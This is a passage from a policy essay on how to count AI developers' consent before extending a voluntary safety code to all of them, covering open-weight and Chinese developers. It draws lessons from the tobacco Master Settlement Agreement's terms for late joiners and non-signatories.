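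Letting companies sign individual chapters gives officials better information. If companies had been required to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI might have refused, and nobody would have known that it could accept the safety rules. The drawback is that each company can choose the chapter that demands the least of it. A legislature could avoid this by extending each chapter separately, with a list of the developers who would have to follow it. Meta would then have to follow the safety chapter because four of its peers had accepted it, and xAI would not have to follow the copyright chapter until enough developers had accepted it.

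### What Zhipu's signature was worth

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu, now Z.ai, and all five of the large American laboratories. Half of the 16 have since signed the whole EU code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A ninth, xAI, has signed the safety chapter but not the whole code. The seven that have not signed the safety chapter are Meta, Zhipu, Inflection AI, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

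The signatories differ again for a newer declaration, the Paris Call on AI safety and security. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed it on 9 November 2026, alongside Canada, France and four other countries, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not on the list.

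| Agreement | Of the five American laboratories | Of the 13 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 5 | 9 (69%) |
| EU code, safety chapter | 4 | 7 (54%) |
| White House accord, 2026 | 5 | 5 (38%) |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 2 | 4 (31%) |

Only the Seoul commitments would pass a two-thirds test among the 13. They would have failed without Zhipu's signature, which raised the share from 8 of 13 (62%) to 9 of 13 (69%).

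Zhipu's signature led to little that outsiders can check. Mobile World Live reported in 2024 that each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. By December 2025 METR had found published policies from ten of the original 16 signatories, but none from Zhipu, Mistral, IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute. This suggests that voluntary signatures are unreliable wherever the company comes from.

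More recent evidence about Chinese developers is worse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, including Z.ai, up to September 2026 and found model-specific safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, which is more relevant to the EU's safety chapter.

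### Every seller, or only firms within reach

Demis Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to cover any frontier model "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese developers take part. He hopes they would see the label "frontier" as a mark of prestige. That may attract some developers, but it would not keep one that expected to fail the tests.

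One argument for counting every company that sells in a market is that they would all have to obey the rule. If only domestic developers had a vote, they could agree on a test that suits their own products and impose it on foreign competitors. A wider count would also give officials better evidence, before they make a rule binding, of whether developers can comply with it. Seven American companies that rent similar data centres and hire from the same universities may all find a requirement easy, while a developer in Hangzhou with less computing power and different engineering practices finds it impossible.

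The opposite argument is that only companies the government can hold to the result should get a vote. A developer with no staff or assets in Europe risks little whether it refuses to sign a code or signs one and ignores it. The AI Act allows fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission would need a way to collect them. If such companies count, their refusals also make it harder to bind everyone else. On the EU's safety chapter, counting the five Chinese developers lowers consent from 88% to 54%, although the EU may never be able to enforce the chapter against some of them.

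Chinese critics object that others are writing the rules and that the rules suit American companies. The *Global Times* made this complaint about Amodei's plan. A DeepSeek engineer quoted in NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* rejected a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology, not from restricting it. If he is right, a code that treats publishing weights mainly as a danger is based on a wrong premise, and no one would learn this from a vote among American companies.

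The objection is stronger against the White House accord than against the EU code. Any developer can sign the code, and its signatories sit on a taskforce with the AI Office that discusses how to apply it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, which covered details such as how developers should monitor models after release. DeepSeek could have joined those discussions by signing. But if Huxiu is right that signing could trigger Chinese export restrictions, DeepSeek's refusal may reflect its government's policy more than its engineers' opinion of the code. Counting that refusal would give Beijing some influence over European law and would not help the Commission judge whether the rule is workable.

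A reasonable compromise is to count the corporate groups that offer advanced models in the market, as Canada could with Tarn, but only those with a local representative who can receive legal orders. The AI Act already requires most developers outside the EU to appoint one. A Chinese developer could then appoint a representative and be both answerable and counted. If it did not, its absence would not raise the threshold for everyone else, but the government could still refuse it access to the market. Disagreements between governments are better settled by treaty than by counting companies, and Uuk reports that Brussels was considering a global agreement after the American midterm elections.

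### Why open-weight developers are hard to weigh

Market access gives a government much less control over an open-weight model, because customers can download it from abroad. Examples from 2026 include Moonshot's Kimi K3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4. The best open-weight model is only six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index, so leaving such developers out would ignore models that were close to the frontier earlier in the same year.

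Revenue understates the importance of open-weight developers because most of the value of their models goes to others. According to Huxiu, the software company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. For every $100 it had paid to use Claude, it would now pay about $5, possibly all of it to a company that rents out chips. In a count by revenue, Anthropic would lose $100 and DeepSeek might gain nothing, although Lindy's customers now depend on DeepSeek's model. Investors seem to look beyond revenue. NDTV Profit cites a report that Moonshot raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion.

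Users are just as hard to count. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products, and an engineer who uses that software may never learn which model is inside. Companies may not know either. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, writes that regulators worry about firms adopting open-source software without realising that it relies heavily on Chinese AI.

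Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use an open-weight model. A programmer's test server that fetches a fresh copy of a model 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 downloads a year for one user. A bank can download the same model once, copy it to its own machines and serve a million customers. People also download several compressed versions and keep only one, or get a copy from a website that reports no figures. A developer that wanted more votes could raise its count by running a program that repeatedly downloaded its model.

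Training compute at least does not depend on what happens after release, but it can understate the capability of a model trained on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is true, their models benefited from computing that Anthropic paid for. Weighting votes by training compute would then give these developers too little weight for the risk their models pose, while weighting by capability would reward them for copying.

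### Consent that stops at the download

When Anthropic signs a safety code, its promises cover nearly every use of Claude, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Moonshot could promise to test Kimi K3 before publishing it, but not how others would use their copies. The AI Office said at the July taskforce meeting that developers may have to analyse real use as part of their monitoring after release. Moonshot can do that for customers of its own online service, but not for copies that others run on their own computers.

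People who have a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually with a tiny fraction of the compute that went into building it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Most people who remove safeguards would stay far below that, so neither Moonshot's signature nor the code's duties for developers would bind them.

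Moonshot could put safety conditions in its licence, but it would have to discover violations before it could sue anyone. The conditions might also affect its duties under the AI Act. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the Act exempts models from some paperwork if their licence is genuinely free and open and their weights, architecture and usage information are public. A licence that banned certain uses might not qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models must meet the full requirements anyway.

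Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Anthropic was able to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight in June 2026, after the US government placed export controls on them, and it restored both two weeks later. If officials discovered that an open model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger would remain even if the developer deleted its own copy. A code that became binding today would therefore not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation. For Moonshot, the useful requirements would be those that apply before the next release, such as outside tests and a duty to withhold the weights of any model that fails them.

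### Four ways to count an open-weight developer

Of the 13 developers, Mistral and the five Chinese companies are the best known for open weights. Meta is harder to classify because it published the weights of a small model in 2026 but kept those of its flagship closed. Constantin reports that Meta had not said which approach it would take when it released Muse Wonder in October. The table applies four possible rules to the signatures on the EU's safety chapter. The compute row assumes, for illustration, that each of the other seven companies used five times as much computing to train its largest model as each of the six.

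| Treatment of the six | Consent to the safety chapter | Who could block a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Full vote, one per company | 7 of 13 (54%) | Any seven developers |
| Vote by training compute | 31 of 41 units (76%) | The six together have only 15% |
| Separate class with its own majority | 6 of 7 closed, 1 of 6 open | Any three of the six |
| Exemption below a capability level | 6 of 7 (86%) if all six are below it | Any four of the remaining seven |

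Giving open-weight developers a full vote is simple and gives them a real say, but it counts their signatures the same as those of closed developers even for duties they cannot fully carry out. Equal counting is acceptable for a rule about tests before release, which both groups can follow. It is much harder to defend for a rule about monitoring users, because by signing, Moonshot would promise something that only the people running its model could deliver.

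Weighting consent by training compute would give the six almost no influence. The closed developers could pass a ban on publishing weights even if all six refused, and they might gain customers from it. Distillation also distorts this measure more than the others.

A separate class would prevent that, since a rule would also need a majority among open-weight developers. But any three of them could veto rules for the whole industry, and the safety chapter would fail, because only one of the six has signed it. A legislature could instead let each class bind only itself, so that the signatures of six closed developers would bind Meta but not the open-weight developers. Meta could then escape by publishing Muse Wonder's weights and joining the other class. This would reward Meta for an irreversible release, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

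An exemption keeps small developers and hobbyists out of the count, whether or not their models are open. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities, but a young company can publish a frontier model, so capability is a better test than size. The level of capability must be set carefully. If the law fixed it at what the best closed models could do in December 2026, open models would probably reach it around the middle of 2027, on Epoch AI's estimate, and their developers would then be counted. If the level rose with the frontier, open models could stay half a year behind and remain exempt indefinitely, however dangerous they became.

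The best of these options is probably to set a fixed capability level and give one vote to each company above it, whether its models are open or closed, as long as the government can reach the company. Suppose Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot had models above the level, and the two Chinese companies had representatives in the EU but had not signed. With the seven closed developers, there would be ten companies, and seven of them, or 70%, would have signed the safety chapter, enough to satisfy a two-thirds rule. The Commission could then require outside tests before Z.ai or Moonshot published its next model, and whoever runs the model would be responsible for duties that only an operator can perform.

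## The tobacco settlement and firms that entered later

A capability level determines which developers can vote on the day of the count. A developer that reaches the level a year later has to follow a code that its competitors wrote without it. Small American cigarette makers were in a similar position after November 1998, when the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states. The states then passed laws that put much of the settlement's cost on companies that had not signed it.

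### Four companies with 97% of the market

The states had sued Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Brown & Williamson over the cost of treating smokers and over advertising that allegedly misled the public and targeted children. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the states dropped their claims. The companies accepted limits on marketing, including bans on cartoons and most billboards, and agreed to pay the states every year in perpetuity, with a base payment of $9 billion for 2009. The four companies had 97.1% of the market in 1997, according to *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

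With that share, the manufacturers did not need a consent threshold, but the agreement set one for the states. The Idaho Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* (2018) made approval final once the settlement had cleared the courts in 80% of the settling states, provided that those states were due 80% of the money. Otherwise, approval became final on 30 June 2000, so slow courts could only delay it.

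### Terms for companies that joined later

More than 50 smaller manufacturers eventually joined the agreement. Those that signed within 60 days, a deadline the parties later extended to 90, paid nothing on market share up to their 1998 level or 125% of their 1997 level, whichever was higher. For example, a company with 0.4% of the market in 1997 and 0.45% in 1998 could sell up to 0.5% without paying.

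A company that joined later got no exemption and owed, with interest, everything it would have paid if it had signed on the first day. The exemption was also zero for any company with no sales in 1997 or 1998, however quickly it signed, so a company founded in 2000 could never have qualified.

The annual base payment of a company that joins is

*B* × (*s* − *e*) ÷ *M*

where *B* is the base payment of the original four, *s* is the company's market share, *e* is its exempt share and *M* is the four's combined share. With *B* at $9 billion and *M* at 90%, a late joiner with 2% of the market pays $200 million. If it takes another two points from the four and *B* stays the same, it pays 9 × 4 ÷ 88, or $409 million, slightly more than double. The Second Circuit noticed that the formula might penalise growth in this way, but did not rule on it because the companies suing had never joined.

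### How the states came to charge non-signatories

A manufacturer that stayed out of the settlement could have undercut the companies that were paying, so the agreement gave the states a financial reason to prevent this. If the signatories' combined market share fell more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, their payments to the states could fall by 3% for each point beyond two. Non-signatories' share rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2003, so the signatories lost 7.7 points, 5.7 more than the two-point allowance. Their payments could therefore have fallen by 17.1%, or about $1.5 billion on a base payment of $9 billion.

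For the cut to apply, a firm of economists also had to find that the settlement was a significant cause of the lost share, and the early signatories had to be shipping fewer cigarettes than in 1997. In *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids hoped and expected that shipments would be lower every year, so success in reducing smoking would help meet one of the conditions for cutting the states' income.

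A state could protect its income by passing an escrow law and enforcing it diligently. The other states then absorbed its share of the cut. In the example above, if states due half of the money had enforced their laws, the rest would have lost 34.2% of their payments instead of 17.1%. Every settling state passed such a law.

The escrow laws required a manufacturer either to join the settlement or to deposit a fixed sum for each cigarette it sold in the state. The state could take the deposit only to pay a judgment or settlement against that manufacturer. Otherwise the manufacturer got it back after 25 years and received the interest in the meantime. New York and several other states later passed laws to enforce the deposits. In New York, a manufacturer had to certify every year that it had either joined or paid. Without the certificate, its cigarettes could not carry a tax stamp and officials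 could seize them.

These laws extended the settlement's costs to non-signatories, but not its rules of conduct. When the Fifth Circuit rejected a free-speech claim in *S&M Brands Inc. v. Caldwell* (2010), it noted that non-signatories kept the advertising and lobbying rights that signatories had given up. An AI code extended this way would be of limited use. A deposit from a developer that refused outside tests could compensate victims after an accident, but it would make an accident less likely only if the developer feared losing the money.

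### Three companies with the same sales

In 2007, late joiners paid an average of $5.07 a carton and non-signatories deposited $5.02. Early joiners paid $2.63, which implies that about 48% of their sales were exempt. The table applies these rates to three companies that each sold ten million cartons that year, with 4.8 million of the early joiner's cartons exempt.

| Company | Cost for the year | Cost of another million cartons | Money it can get back |
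|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiner | $26.4 million | $5.07 million | None |
| Late joiner | $50.7 million, plus any back payments | $5.07 million | None |
| Non-signatory | $50.2 million in deposits | $5.02 million | All of it after 25 years, unless the state wins a claim |

If the late joiner had sold as much in each of the three years before it signed, it would also owe about $152 million at the same rate, before interest.

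The non-signatory's deposit costs it less than the amount it sets aside. Suppose the escrow account pays 4% a year and the company could earn 8% by investing the money in its own business. Each dollar deposited then costs it about 43 cents in present value, or $21 million on the year's sales. That is less than even the early joiner pays, but the non-signatory must deposit the full $50 million in cash every year and has no protection from lawsuits.

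The early joiner saves $24.3 million a year compared with the late joiner, but this need not make its cigarettes cheaper. The trial court in the New York case accepted expert evidence that companies set prices by the cost of selling one more carton, which is the same for both. The exemption gives the early joiner extra profit, which could still help it survive a price war.

### The release formula

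As first written, the escrow laws let a non-signatory immediately recover any part of its deposit above the state's share of what the company would have paid under the settlement on its nationwide sales. New York's share of the settlement money was 12.76%, so a company that sold all its cigarettes there could recover about 87.24% of its deposit. At the 2007 rate, the non-signatory in the table would have had $6.4 million left in escrow, or 64 cents a carton, instead of $50.2 million. A company that sold the same number of cigarettes across the country got nothing back.

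The Washington State Legislature (2003) warned that a manufacturer could use these refunds to undercut signatories by concentrating its sales in a few states. Legislators had presumably meant to keep non-signatories from paying more than signatories, but they compared sales in one state with sales in all states.

New York corrected the formula in 2003, and other states made similar changes. A company can now recover only the part of its deposit above what it would have paid as a signatory on the same cigarettes. The Maine Legislature specified that the old formula would return if the courts struck down both the new one and a version of the law without any such formula.

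The Fifth Circuit wrote in 2010 that all the settling states had closed the loophole, but Missouri had not. Tobacco Law Blog's *Allocable Share Legislation Introduced in Missouri* (2012) reports that attempts to repeal it failed narrowly in 2002 and 2006, and that small wholesalers and retailers defeated another in 2011. A copy of the Missouri statute on the legal database Counsel Stack still contains the original formula. The large manufacturers cited that formula as a reason for withholding payments, although the settlement required Missouri only to enforce its original law.

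### Whether the laws protected the incumbents

Two cigarette importers, Freedom Holdings and International Tobacco Partners, sued New York in 2002. They argued that the settlement was a cartel and that the state's laws forced them into it. The largest companies could raise prices to cover their payments, and the laws would stop anyone else from charging much less.

The states answered that a company outside the settlement would otherwise profit from avoiding costs that its competitors bore. The Oregon Legislature made the same point in draft findings, stating that manufacturers that settled pay millions of dollars a year while the others make no direct payments. Even an entrant that had never misled a smoker would sell cigarettes that made people ill, and the deposit was meant to ensure that it could pay if a court found it liable.

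In 2004 the appeals court allowed the importers' lawsuit to continue. It reasoned that, if their claims were true, the laws might in effect let the largest manufacturers set prices for everyone. It could not yet tell whether New York was pursuing health policy or a share of monopoly profits. The importers then lost at trial, where their executives testified that they set their own prices and figures showed that manufacturers that had not signed the settlement had grown.

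| Group | Market share, 1997 | Market share, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| Other signatories | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Non-signatories | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The Second Circuit upheld the judgment in 2010. It reasoned that a charge imposed by the state is not an agreement between competitors, even if some companies benefit from it. It added that a company cannot sue its rivals for conspiring to raise their own prices, because their higher prices help it compete.

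The growth in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The non-signatories' share peaked at 8.1% in 2003, when the release formula was still helping them, and then fell by 2.7 points. About two points of that fall came from General Tobacco joining the settlement in 2004. The remaining non-signatories therefore seem to have lost a little share after the states closed the loophole. The official figures also leave out many sales over the internet or on Indian reservations, so the true trend is uncertain.

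Areeda and Hovenkamp, whose antitrust treatise the court cites, had criticised an earlier ruling in the case for weighing the settlement's health benefits. They thought health policy should not operate through "an unsupervised cartel agreement". The appeals court avoided the issue by deciding that the importers had not proved their antitrust claim.

A legislature can avoid at least one of the settlement's faults. The states lost money when newcomers took business from the signatories, so they had a reason to restrain newcomers whether or not this improved public health. If developers' fees pay for testing AI models, the testing agency's income should not depend on those developers keeping their market share.

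### General Tobacco's back payments

General Tobacco began selling cigarettes in 2000, paid into escrow for several years and joined the settlement in 2004. It had about 2% of the market, the largest share of any non-signatory. According to the Sixth Circuit's *VIBO Corp., Inc. v. Conway* (2012), it decided to join after states made the escrow laws more burdensome. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that it later complained that wholesalers and retailers would hardly risk handling a brand outside the settlement. The complaint is plausible, because the states also released the signatories' distributors and retailers from legal claims.

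General Tobacco paid about $600 million into the settlement, roughly a third of it in back payments, and eventually could not pay the rest. Tobacco Law Blog's *General Tobacco MSA Challenge Rejected by Appellate Court* (2012) reports that the states agreed to reduce what it owed but other signatories objected. No signatory had a vote on a newcomer's terms, but a "most favoured nation" clause entitled the original four to any better terms the states gave a company joining later. Helping General Tobacco could therefore have cost the states far more than the amount they forgave.

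General Tobacco sued the manufacturers and the attorneys general, and lost without a trial. The Sixth Circuit held that the manufacturers were immune from its antitrust claims, partly because the law protects companies that petition or negotiate with a government. It also held that General Tobacco had waived its rights when it joined, regardless of what officials had told it during the negotiations. A newcomer that signs an AI code could find itself in the same position, so the statute should guarantee fair terms in advance.

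### A developer that arrives a year late

In a hypothetical case, officials count the five large AI laboratories in January 2027. Four of them have signed a code that requires outside tests before release, and the government extends the code to the fifth under an 80% rule. A new developer, Sorrel, reaches the frontier in January 2028 with annual revenue of $500 million.

The simplest protection for Sorrel is a right to join on the same terms as everybody else, which rules out anything like the early joiners' exemption. If the code exempted models that the first signatories already had on the market, Sorrel would have to test its own model even if it were no more dangerous than theirs. An exempt model could also help somebody carry out an attack, which is a more serious harm than the money the states lost on an exempt carton.

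Back payments are harder to judge. If the four signatories had spent $300 million on a testing centre, a one-sixth share would cost Sorrel $50 million, or 10% of its revenue. If latecomers never paid, laboratories would have a reason to wait, but Sorrel had no frontier model in 2027, so it was not waiting. A fair rule would charge back payments to a laboratory that was above the capability level and refused to contribute, but let Sorrel pay for each test it used. Any guarantee of equal treatment should also protect Sorrel, by giving it whatever concessions the first signatories obtain.

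Equal terms can still burden a small company more. A $20 million audit is 4% of Sorrel's revenue but about 0.03% of OpenAI's reported run rate. Exempting companies below a certain size, as the statutes that define frontier developers by size do, helps a company while it is growing. But the tobacco exemption depended on past sales, so it gave a new company nothing. If every manufacturer's first five million cartons a year had been exempt, the three companies in the earlier example would have had the same allowance.

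Sorrel would lose its protection when it crossed the capability level, as it should under a safety rule. But if a test takes three months and Sorrel's duties begin only when officials confirm that it has crossed the level, it could release the model before anyone has examined it. To prevent this, the law would have to require notice when Sorrel starts a training run that could plausibly take it over the level. Sorrel would then be bound in time, but nobody would have asked whether it could work under the code.

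A fresh count would include Sorrel. If officials held one as soon as Sorrel crossed the level, its signature would raise consent to five of six, or 83%, while its refusal would lower consent to 67% and the code would fail. Sorrel would therefore have considerable bargaining power on its first day at the frontier. The laboratory that had refused in 2027 would also have a reason to help Sorrel get there, perhaps by renting it chips, since a larger total could undo the code. A changing total also complicated the shipping conventions.

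Counting at fixed intervals makes this harder to arrange but leaves Sorrel without a vote for longer. With a count every three years, it would follow the code for two years before anyone asked for its consent. Annual counts would shorten the wait, but the tobacco settlement shows how long disputes over yearly figures can last. The Maryland Attorney General's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* is an arbitration award, apparently from November 2023, about payment reductions for 2005 to 2007. Other states and manufacturers grew tired of disputing past years, and the Nebraska Attorney General's *2018-2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (2020) settled reductions for years that had not yet happened. Counting six laboratories would be easier than measuring a national cigarette market, but Sorrel's lawyers could still dispute whether its model had crossed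 the level.

The settlement has no expiry date. Counsel Stack's *S&M Brands, Inc. v. Stein*, a North Carolina opinion, describes the original companies' payments as continuing "in perpetuity". An AI code could instead lapse after three years unless enough developers renewed it. Sorrel would vote in January 2030, and the others would have to consider its views when revising the text. With six developers, an 80% rule requires five signatures, so any two could end the code by not signing. A signatory that regretted its 2027 promise would need only one ally, and it could demand concessions for renewing as the deadline approached. The tests would also stop during any gap, however dangerous the models had become.

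A failed count should therefore lead to a review instead of ending the code. Sorrel would have to run the tests starting with its first frontier model, at the same price per test as everyone else, and could ask the agency within six months to change any requirement that did not suit its methods. If fewer than five of the six developers supported the code at the next scheduled count, the agency would have to hold a hearing and decide publicly whether to keep, amend or withdraw it. The tests would continue until the agency decided, so neither Sorrel nor an incumbent could escape them by withholding a signature.
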